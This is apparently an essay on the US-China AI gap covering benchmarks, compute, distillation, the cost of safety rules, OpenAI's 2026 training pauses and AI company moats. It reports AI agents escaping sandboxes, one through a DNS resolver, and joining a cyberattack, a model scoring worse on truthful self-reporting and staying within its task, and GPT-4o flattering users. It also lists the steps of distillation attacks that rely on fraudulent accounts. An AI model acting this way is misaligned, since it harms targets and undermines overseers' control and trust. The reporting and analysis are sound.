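| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, estimated by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

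### Turning test scores into months

CAISI and Epoch AI compare models using a method from school examinations, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and averaging raw scores would not work well. In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first had the same ability.

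CAISI scored the ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The closest American match to DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

By DeepSeek's own account, its model was about as good as American models only two months old. DeepSeek's account differs from CAISI's because they use different tests. DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers choose which results to publish and can train their models for well-known tests, and public questions sometimes end up in the training data. CAISI belongs to a government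 that wants America to be ahead, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) takes its figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. Scores on an easy test bunch up near 100%, so a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability. DeepSeek's model scored only six points below GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, but it got 10% of the questions wrong, compared with 4% for GPT-5.5.

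A figure in months can also mislead, because most estimates measure how long ago the best American model was as good as China's best is now. Someone deciding whether to pause needs to know how long China will take to match today's best American model, which could be much longer. In April 2026 Anthropic released a powerful model, Mythos Preview, to selected users. scaling01 expects Chinese models to match it in March 2027, 11 months later, if past trends continue.

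The two figures differ most after the frontier has jumped. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points since January, and put the lag at four months. But Epoch AI finds the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months.

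All these estimates compare released models, but companies use their best models internally first. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview in February 2026, more than three months before the company released Fable 5, a model of similar ability. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but scaling01 suspects that American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month to their delay before release. This testing makes the American lead look smaller than it is, even if it doesn't slow research.

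### What Kimi K3 showed

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, just behind those two models, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026). At the time, Fable 5 was five weeks old and GPT-5.6 Sol was one week old.

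Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and scaling01 points out that none tested hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. Epoch AI found that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. K3 also did much worse than the best American models at cyberattacks.

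This is why K3's lag depends so heavily on the index. Agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. It may be the right measure of competition for customers, and K3 was almost level on it. Epoch's index is broader, which makes it better for judging the race to build AGI, and K3 was still several months behind on it. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* similarly estimated the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine.

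Price also matters to customers. Axios reported that K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which ranked below K3 in a general comparison of text answers. But developers charge by the token, a piece of a word, so a model with a low price per token can be expensive if it writes a lot. CAISI therefore compared the cost of completing whole tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

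The gap may have grown again since July. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, though this is a forecast rather than a measurement.

### Ten times the compute

The United States is further ahead in compute than in models. In 2025, Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, and equated this to a lead of one to two years. He does not derive the length of the lead, but it follows from how fast training runs grow. If the compute that developers use for their largest models grows g-fold each year, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of log 10 ÷ log g years, which is one year if g is 10 and two years if g is about 3.2.

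Epoch AI's estimates fall within this range. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train in 2023. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage equals a lead of about 20 months.

Yet Chinese models are less than 20 months behind. One reason is that the tenfold figure covers all the chips in each country. Several competing developers split the American chips and use many of them to serve customers.

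Compute is also a poor guide to how good a single model will be. In November 2025, four months after Grok 4 came out, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. It used less than a hundredth of the compute that Epoch estimates for Grok 4 and scored only 2.4 ECI points lower, or about two months of normal progress. An American model, OpenAI's GPT-5, also used much less compute than Grok 4, perhaps an eighth, and beat both models. Alexander sees no strong evidence that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently, and thinks most advances in either country soon reach the other.

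Extra compute remains useful after training. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times as many chips, that country could run about ten times as many copies and put more AI agents to work on weapons, business or research. None of the tests in the table measure this difference.

### How a lead leaks

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people deciding whether to slow down should ask what the gap would be if America slowed down. They separate what China develops with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States. What it gets from the United States includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, and American models that Chinese engineers use as tools. It also includes training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practices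 tasks and a program grades it. Chinese developers can buy some of these from their makers.

American and Chinese developers can each use the research that the other publishes. Chinese developers publish many of their methods. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Researchers who change jobs also take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, and a competitor can save months by not repeating those experiments.

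Sometimes a product's existence gives rivals enough of a hint to build something similar, as o1 did for DeepSeek. When OpenAI released the first o1 models on September 12, 2024, it hid their full reasoning from users. But it said in its announcement that it had trained the models to reason with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, and that they did better with more time to think. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later, on January 20, 2025. On Epoch's index, R1 scored higher than the small version of o1 from September but about three points lower than the full o1 from December.

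The lead then grew again. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from a Washington think tank, estimates from Epoch's chart that the gap was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when R1 came out and 9 points in November 2025. Copying an idea helped DeepSeek catch up with o1, but it didn't help DeepSeek match the models that followed.

Aschenbrenner feared that a spy would steal a model's weights. Such a theft would leak far more than any of this, though the thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

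### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. When the target is a closed American model, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer gets access. Anthropic does not allow use from China, so the developer opens accounts under false identities or goes through a "transfer station", a relay that hides where requests come from.
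2. It sends the stronger model, or "teacher", large numbers of questions and tasks in the areas where its own model is weak, such as programming.
3. It collects the answers and throws out the bad ones. For example, it can run each program the teacher wrote and keep only those that work.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", on the remaining examples. For each token in an answer, the training program adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to produce that token.
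5. It can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers, and use the grades as rewards in further training.

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the tokens it outputs, so they get less information from each answer. A student model can still learn a lot from a worked solution to a hard problem.

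Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, an average of nearly 700 for each of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba. SCSP puts the new total at 44.8 million exchanges or more, and lists at least 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

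OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to Just Security, it told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

Chinese documents also point to widespread distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show Chinese organizations finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train their models on the output of American ones, partly to make up for the chip controls. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and says that leading developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but it objects that the Chinese companies used false accounts and broke its terms of service.

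### How much of the catch-up it explains

Just Security says China's efficiency gains clearly did not come from engineering alone. scaling01 agrees that distillation accounts for some of the progress, but thinks nobody knows how much. Companies in both countries have a stake in the answer, because American companies want government protection from cheaper competitors and Chinese companies want credit for their engineering.

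If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion, while developers typically train a large model on more than ten trillion. So distillation can't replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge. It is more useful in the later stages, where a few million good examples can teach a model to reason or use software.

The counts for each company also fit poorly with the idea that distillation explains everything. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax took almost four times as much as Moonshot, but Moonshot built K3. DeepSeek took very little. But Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service, and these companies may also have used other American models.

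K3's uneven results are more suggestive of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weakness at cyberattacks supports the accusation. Distillation would help most with the skills Moonshot copied, and programming was one of the targets. But K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had simply concentrated on skills customers pay for.

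scaling01 finds that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain that, but so could the fact that it is easier to follow a known path than to find a new one. SCSP, which wants stronger measures against distillation, also acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate the two causes.

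A successful crackdown would provide better evidence. If American companies blocked most distillation and Chinese progress slowed sharply within a few months, that would show that distillation had mattered a great deal. It would also mean the United States could pause for longer without losing its lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves special attention because it may matter a lot and is easier to stop than most other leaks.

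### Whether AI research by AI could make the lead last

A lead could survive these leaks if the leader's own AI sped up its research faster than rivals could copy the results. Suppose AI doubles the speed of American research but makes Chinese research only 60% faster, because China has weaker models. In a year the Americans would do work that used to take 24 months, and the Chinese would do work that used to take about 19, so the lead would grow by almost five months of work at the old pace. Better American models could then widen the difference in speed.

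It would also help the leader if a company kept its best model for its own research, because rivals couldn't distill it. If AI did most of the research, a country's research workforce would depend on its chips as well as its scientists, so America's compute advantage would matter more than it does now.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published data on how much AI is speeding up their research. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, a September interview by Lambert (2026), Denain, of Epoch AI, did not think the data were strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. He was most struck that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on its coding agent every month, but he noted that some of them might only have switched from ChatGPT. He also doubted that the companies had seen anything much more alarming in private. Still, he considers the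 possibility of such an acceleration important enough to track.

Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns because people find the easy improvements first, and this is the main argument against a runaway lead. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the research it can do, and that the first doubling takes three months. If every further doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, the next two will take four and a half months and then almost seven. The leader will slow down before its rival does, so the gap will narrow. If every doubling requires only one and a half times as much research, the next two will take about ten weeks and then seven. In principle, all the later doublings would fit into the same year, though a shortage of chips or electricity would stop the process at some point. A rival six months behind might then never catch up.

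No evidence from 2026 settles which case is closer to the truth. Experiments will probably slow the process somewhat, because a training run can take weeks even if an AI designs it quickly. Chinese developers can also use AI to speed up their research. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which saves time and money on every experiment.

The gap between released American and Chinese models narrowed from about 9 ECI points in November 2025 to 5 in July 2026, when SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. If AI research were already making the American lead grow on its own, that gap should be widening. The American lead in unreleased models could still be growing. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's scores are rising by 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Zhipu, the fastest-improving Chinese developer. Anthropic's figure falls to 18 without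 Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate.

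## What caution costs, and whether competition has reduced it

Caution can lose the United States its lead over China only if it delays American developers by more than the length of that lead. Estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from about six weeks to about eight months. The delays caused by different precautions vary even more widely. Publishing a safety policy barely delays a developer, while a long pause in training could use up the whole lead.

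### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander tried to put a price on safety rules at Astral Codex Ten. He looked at what California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball had in common. All three would make the largest developers:

- publish a safety policy, and the document that describes how their models should behave;
- test whether a model could hack critical infrastructure, create biological weapons or cause some other mass-casualty event;
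- tell the government if it could;
- refrain from punishing employees who report violations.

He bases the cost of testing on two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, which run similar tests on budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company, which would pay higher salaries. He expects GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% overall. He adds another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expects safety advocates to ask for next. With 2% added to its costs, a developer that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best could train one 9.8 times as big.

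That arithmetic is correct. If the compute used to train the largest models grows fourfold each year, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, the developer can make up the 2% in about five days, a delay that happens once rather than every year.

The weakest step is the cost of training GPT-6. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says American companies spent roughly $100 million on training a model comparable to DeepSeek's R1, and Alexander's figure is at least 250 times that. If a training run cost $2.5 billion instead, the same tests would add 1%, and the tenfold allowance for staff and delay would bring the total to 10%. Here is what various costs would do to a tenfold advantage in compute:

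| Cost | Advantage left | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Alexander's estimate) | 9.8x | 5 days |
| 10% (the same tests on a cheaper model) | 9.1x | 25 days |
| Ten rules that each add 10% of the original cost | 5x | 6 months |
| Selling China enough chips to cut the advantage to 2x | 2x | 14 months |

These times are probably too long, because Chinese models are closer to the frontier than China's share of compute would suggest. The third row supports the worry that small burdens add up, since ten rules that each look acceptable could together use up most of the lead.

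Alexander responds to this objection that chip exports matter far more. He notes that the office responsible for stopping chip smuggling has only about $50 million a year for the job. This is a good answer to people who oppose safety rules but favor selling chips to China. For people who oppose both, a better answer is to add up the cost of all the rules before passing another.

He also thinks some rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased weights, and preventing one theft could save far more than five days. Light rules might also prevent an accident that would lead to much heavier rules, as the September 11 attacks did in aviation.

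Alexander's estimate covers testing and disclosure. It excludes pauses, because most people who want one want China to join. It also excludes limits on the size of training runs and rules on how ordinary organizations use AI. He criticizes a 2024 Colorado law that would have schools, hospitals and businesses assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. He thinks such rules could do more damage than safety tests because they discourage adoption, which is where China hopes to win.

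### What American law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. There is no equivalent federal law.

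SB 53 lets each company decide most of what its plan contains. It does not require developers to get state approval before releasing a model, or forbid them to release one that fails a test, so it imposes no fixed delay. Many developers had adopted similar policies before the law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

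Published figures for the cost of complying are still estimates like Alexander's. Repealing California's law might save little, because American companies that sell in Europe also have to follow European rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California law and the European Union's AI Act.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' own safety policies go further than the law, but some let the company weaken its safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Since April 2025 it has allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully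 increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic put a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024, and promised that if it used the clause, it would press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its decision to adopt the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them.

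The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from a model without safeguards, adding safeguards to a second model prevents little harm. But the reasoning does not work for loss of control, because a rival's badly controlled AI does not make OpenAI's any safer, and a second badly controlled system adds to the danger.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to keep such a commitment alone while competitors pressed ahead.

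There is also evidence of shorter testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to test o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but some dangers appear only after people have used a model for weeks.

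So competition has reduced caution, though most of the pressure seems to come from other American companies. None of the three clauses mentions China, and even if China stopped developing AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers. Arbel and Tokson suspect that the race gives some developers "a convenient alibi" for putting safety second.

### Why OpenAI paused twice

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, which is too risky for an American developer if the race argument is right. In July, thousands of its AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

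OpenAI already had a system to monitor the reasoning its models write out as they work, which could have warned it. *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's summary of a TIME cover story, reports that OpenAI had not switched the system on because it underestimated the models. Skipping this precaution saved some compute and led to a two-week pause.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning for the newest models it meant to release. That pause had already ended, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

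The company's second reason to be careful was that early tests suggested its next model, Astra, might be extremely good at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1, and Astra became the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

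On September 20, another agent escaped while working on a search task without internet access. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This time the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). In July, according to Bernie Sanders's office, OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice.

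OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again and resumed on October 1, this time without internet access during training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). President Trump rejected calls for the rest of the industry to slow down, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

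During the second pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, the model did worse than before on tests of whether it reported its own actions truthfully and whether it stayed within its authorized task.

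### What the pauses cost

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service kept running, so customers would have noticed only that new models came later. The clearest commercial loss was the October release. On the day OpenAI's decision became public, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it said worked over 30% faster than its predecessor.

OpenAI was already behind. Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion in August and OpenAI's was about $40 billion, according to TIME figures reported by 爱范儿. Two weeks without some kinds of training cannot explain a gap that large. Sam Altman blamed mistakes in product direction and research.

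China did not visibly gain from the pauses. In late November, analysts were warning that Chinese models might fall further behind American ones. But this is a weak test of what a national pause would do, because the American lead depends on the best American models, and Anthropic had no general pause. According to 北京商报, it did move about 150 engineers to safety and reliability and stop training it considered non-essential.

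The new monitoring may slow development more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the compute used by the models it watches. If a developer had to use 20% more compute for everything, a tenfold compute advantage would fall to 8.3x, a loss of about seven weeks of lead. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work. A developer that takes these dangers seriously may still slow down much more than American law requires.

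Competition can also encourage caution, because a company that needs scarce researchers has to care whether they think it is being reckless. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. But OpenAI stopped only after its agents had escaped. The pauses therefore show that a company can respond to an accident without serious harm to itself, but not that it will stop in time to prevent one.

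### Whether deregulation makes either country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disputes that a country becomes more secure by giving up oversight for speed. He argues that it would only if a burst of speed produced a lasting lead, rules slowed developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first added more security than hasty deployment took away. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

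He argues that leads don't last, citing a popular chatbot ranking on which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months. Estimates of the gap in months also suggest that leads are short.

Abiri's evidence that good rules don't slow developers comes mostly from other industries. In Britain, a supervised trial scheme for new financial products cut the time companies needed to get authorization by 40%. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees to fund the work and later reformed the process. These cases show that a well-run review is faster than a badly run one, not that review adds no delay. A ten-month review would be longer than the American lead in AI. Abiri also concedes that bad rules can be very expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks'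 costs by more than $50 billion a year.

His evidence about China is more useful because it shows that Chinese developers also face rules. Since 2023, China has required security assessments before companies release chatbots to the public. Baidu, one of its largest technology companies, had to hold back ERNIE Bot for about six months. Most leading Chinese models later passed in weeks, once the paperwork was standard. David Sacks was therefore wrong to imply that only American companies faced such rules, although China's are partly about political content. Beijing also weighs caution against speed. It dropped a plan to license every such service in advance, and Reuters reported that it wanted to support the industry.

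Abiri's title refers to what happens when both countries drop safeguards to get ahead. If the United States drops one to gain a month and China responds by dropping one of its own, neither gets ahead, and people in both countries live with more dangerous AI. Criminals can use models from either country to write malware or clone an official's voice, and might later use them to help make biological weapons.

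This is a good argument against removing safeguards when doing so would save little time. It is weaker if China would not respond, or if a short lead could be decisive. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. But he replies that a misaligned AGI might be impossible to recall, so the country that hurried to build it could end up worse off than if it had lost the race.

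### Companies that cannot wait

A country that is several months ahead can delay a few weeks for safety work, but a company's lead over its nearest competitor may be too short for that. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, and OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6 about a month later. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios pointed out that OpenAI's first pause could put the two on different release schedules. A company that pauses alone could lose customers, investors and staff to a competitor in the same city.

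This is a reason for the kind of law Amodei wants, which would bind every American company at once, not a reason for the country to be less careful. OpenAI seems to agree. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading developers and government measures to change their incentives. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

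If every American developer paused for the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses, the United States would lose at most 25 days of its lead over China, and less if Chinese developers relied on copying. Twenty-five days is about a tenth of the highest estimate of that lead and more than half of the lowest.

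## Whether AI companies have moats, and who gains from talk of a race

A company with a strong moat could pause for safety and keep its customers, but one with a weak moat has to hurry and has a reason to ask the government for protection from its rivals. The strength of their moats therefore affects how cautious AI companies can be and what they tell Washington about China.

### The Google memo

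The best-known argument that these moats don't exist is a memo a Google researcher wrote for his colleagues in spring 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer.

The memo starts with the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta released the model's code without the weights in February 2023, and the weights leaked about a week later. Hobbyists then improved the model with a technique called low-rank adaptation. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds almost 17 million numbers, and ordinary training adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation leaves the table unchanged and trains a correction to add to it. In the simplest case, the correction is one column of 4,096 numbers multiplied by one row of 4,096, so training adjusts only about 8,000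 numbers. Sernau reported that people were customizing models this way in an evening for around $100.

He concluded that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He thought Google's secrets would not protect it, because its researchers kept leaving and taking what they knew to other companies. He wanted Google to publish some small models and profit from the products people built on them, as it had with Chrome and Android.

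Sernau was right that ideas would leak, and both Google and OpenAI now release some open models. But he was wrong about what customers would pay for. His evidence that small models had caught up came mostly from comparisons of chat answers, where a weak model can look almost as good as a strong one. Companies now pay for long programming jobs, where the difference is much easier to see. The open models that compete for this work are also much larger than hobby projects. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than 200 times as many as the 13-billion-weight models that impressed Sernau.

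### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald thought that was too high, given "the many unknowns surrounding moats". To go public, Anthropic had to publish its accounts, beginning with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This table combines figures from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor research profile, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The last two figures for January to March are calculated from the nine-month totals.

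| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Revenue per dollar spent on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | $1.40 |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $2.08 |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion to rent expensive short-term compute and about $2 billion set aside to match donations. Without the donations, it would have made a profit, so its loss that quarter doesn't show that competitors were taking its profits.

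Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is less than 4% of third-quarter revenue, which is mild for a price war. SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic's pricing power and margins to help it extend its lead over closed and open competitors.

But revenue grew by only 47% in the third quarter, after growing by 144% in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes much of the slowdown to users' dislike of several Anthropic releases and to how impressive OpenAI's Astra was. If this is right, Anthropic's sales depend heavily on how its latest model compares with its competitors'.

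Anthropic also reports that its existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. This shows how quickly they are adopting AI but not whether they are loyal to Anthropic, since they could be increasing their spending at OpenAI even faster.

### Compute, capital and data

Compute is the best protection against newcomers. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on it, half of that before 2031, and very few companies could raise so much money. But the commitments also endanger Anthropic, because it has to pay even if customers leave. It owes almost $70 billion for the 12 months after September, when its sales were running at about $80 billion a year. The spending doesn't protect it from Google, which designs its own chips and is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers.

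Private data now looks like a weaker moat than it once did. Developers of popular chatbots were expected to collect more conversations, use them to improve their models, and so attract more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that reinforcement learning has made this cycle unimportant. Developers now most need hard problems with checkable answers and realistic environments for models to practice in, and competitors can build or buy those.

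Too much user data can even make a model worse. Goldstein and Salib cite a version of GPT-4o that learned to flatter people because OpenAI had trained it too heavily on their preferences. They accept that user data could matter again if models have to learn physical trades, for instance by watching an electrician on video and telling him what to do.

### Switching costs, distribution, tools and trust

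PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that the company's moat is Claude Code, its programming agent. PitchBook credits Claude Code with 54% of coding by large organizations. Customers have connected it to the systems that test and release their software, so replacing it takes work. PitchBook expects a lead on benchmarks to fade within 6 to 12 months but expects these connections to last.

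Customers can still leave without breaking a contract. At the end of September, they had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic earns in a quarter. Sacra finds that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which is better. Better AI may also make switching easier, since an agent could rewrite the parts of a company's software that tie it to a particular model.

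Distribution matters most for consumers, who seldom compare models. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and Google can put Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome. Businesses shop around more. According to figures from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in April, despite having a far smaller audience.

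Tools built around a model are easy to copy. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI had released a rival by April. Tools can also help companies other than the model's developer keep their customers. Cursor, a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, so it kept its customers while depending less on Anthropic. When Anthropic sells its own tools, it also competes with the companies that buy its models. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered that market.

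A bank that would never send its records to a server in China may still use a Chinese model hosted in the United States. The American company Fireworks runs Kimi K3 on US servers and offers to keep none of the customer's data. Closed American models have their own risks, including loss of access. When the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic had to suspend them for every customer. Nobody else can switch off an open model that a customer runs on its own computers.

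Maintaining trust also costs money. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It gives up some of that money whenever it enforces those rules. A developer that has published its weights usually can't see who is misusing them, so it doesn't have to choose between enforcing its rules and keeping the revenue.

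### How much cheap rivals matter

Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1, its model for demanding jobs, so some customers pay five times as much for a better model. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 for o3 but only $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor. Any given level of ability therefore soon becomes cheap, though companies can still charge a high price for the best model available.

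Customers notice how much they pay for AI. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, called the danger of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" for AI companies. He said some open models were just as good.

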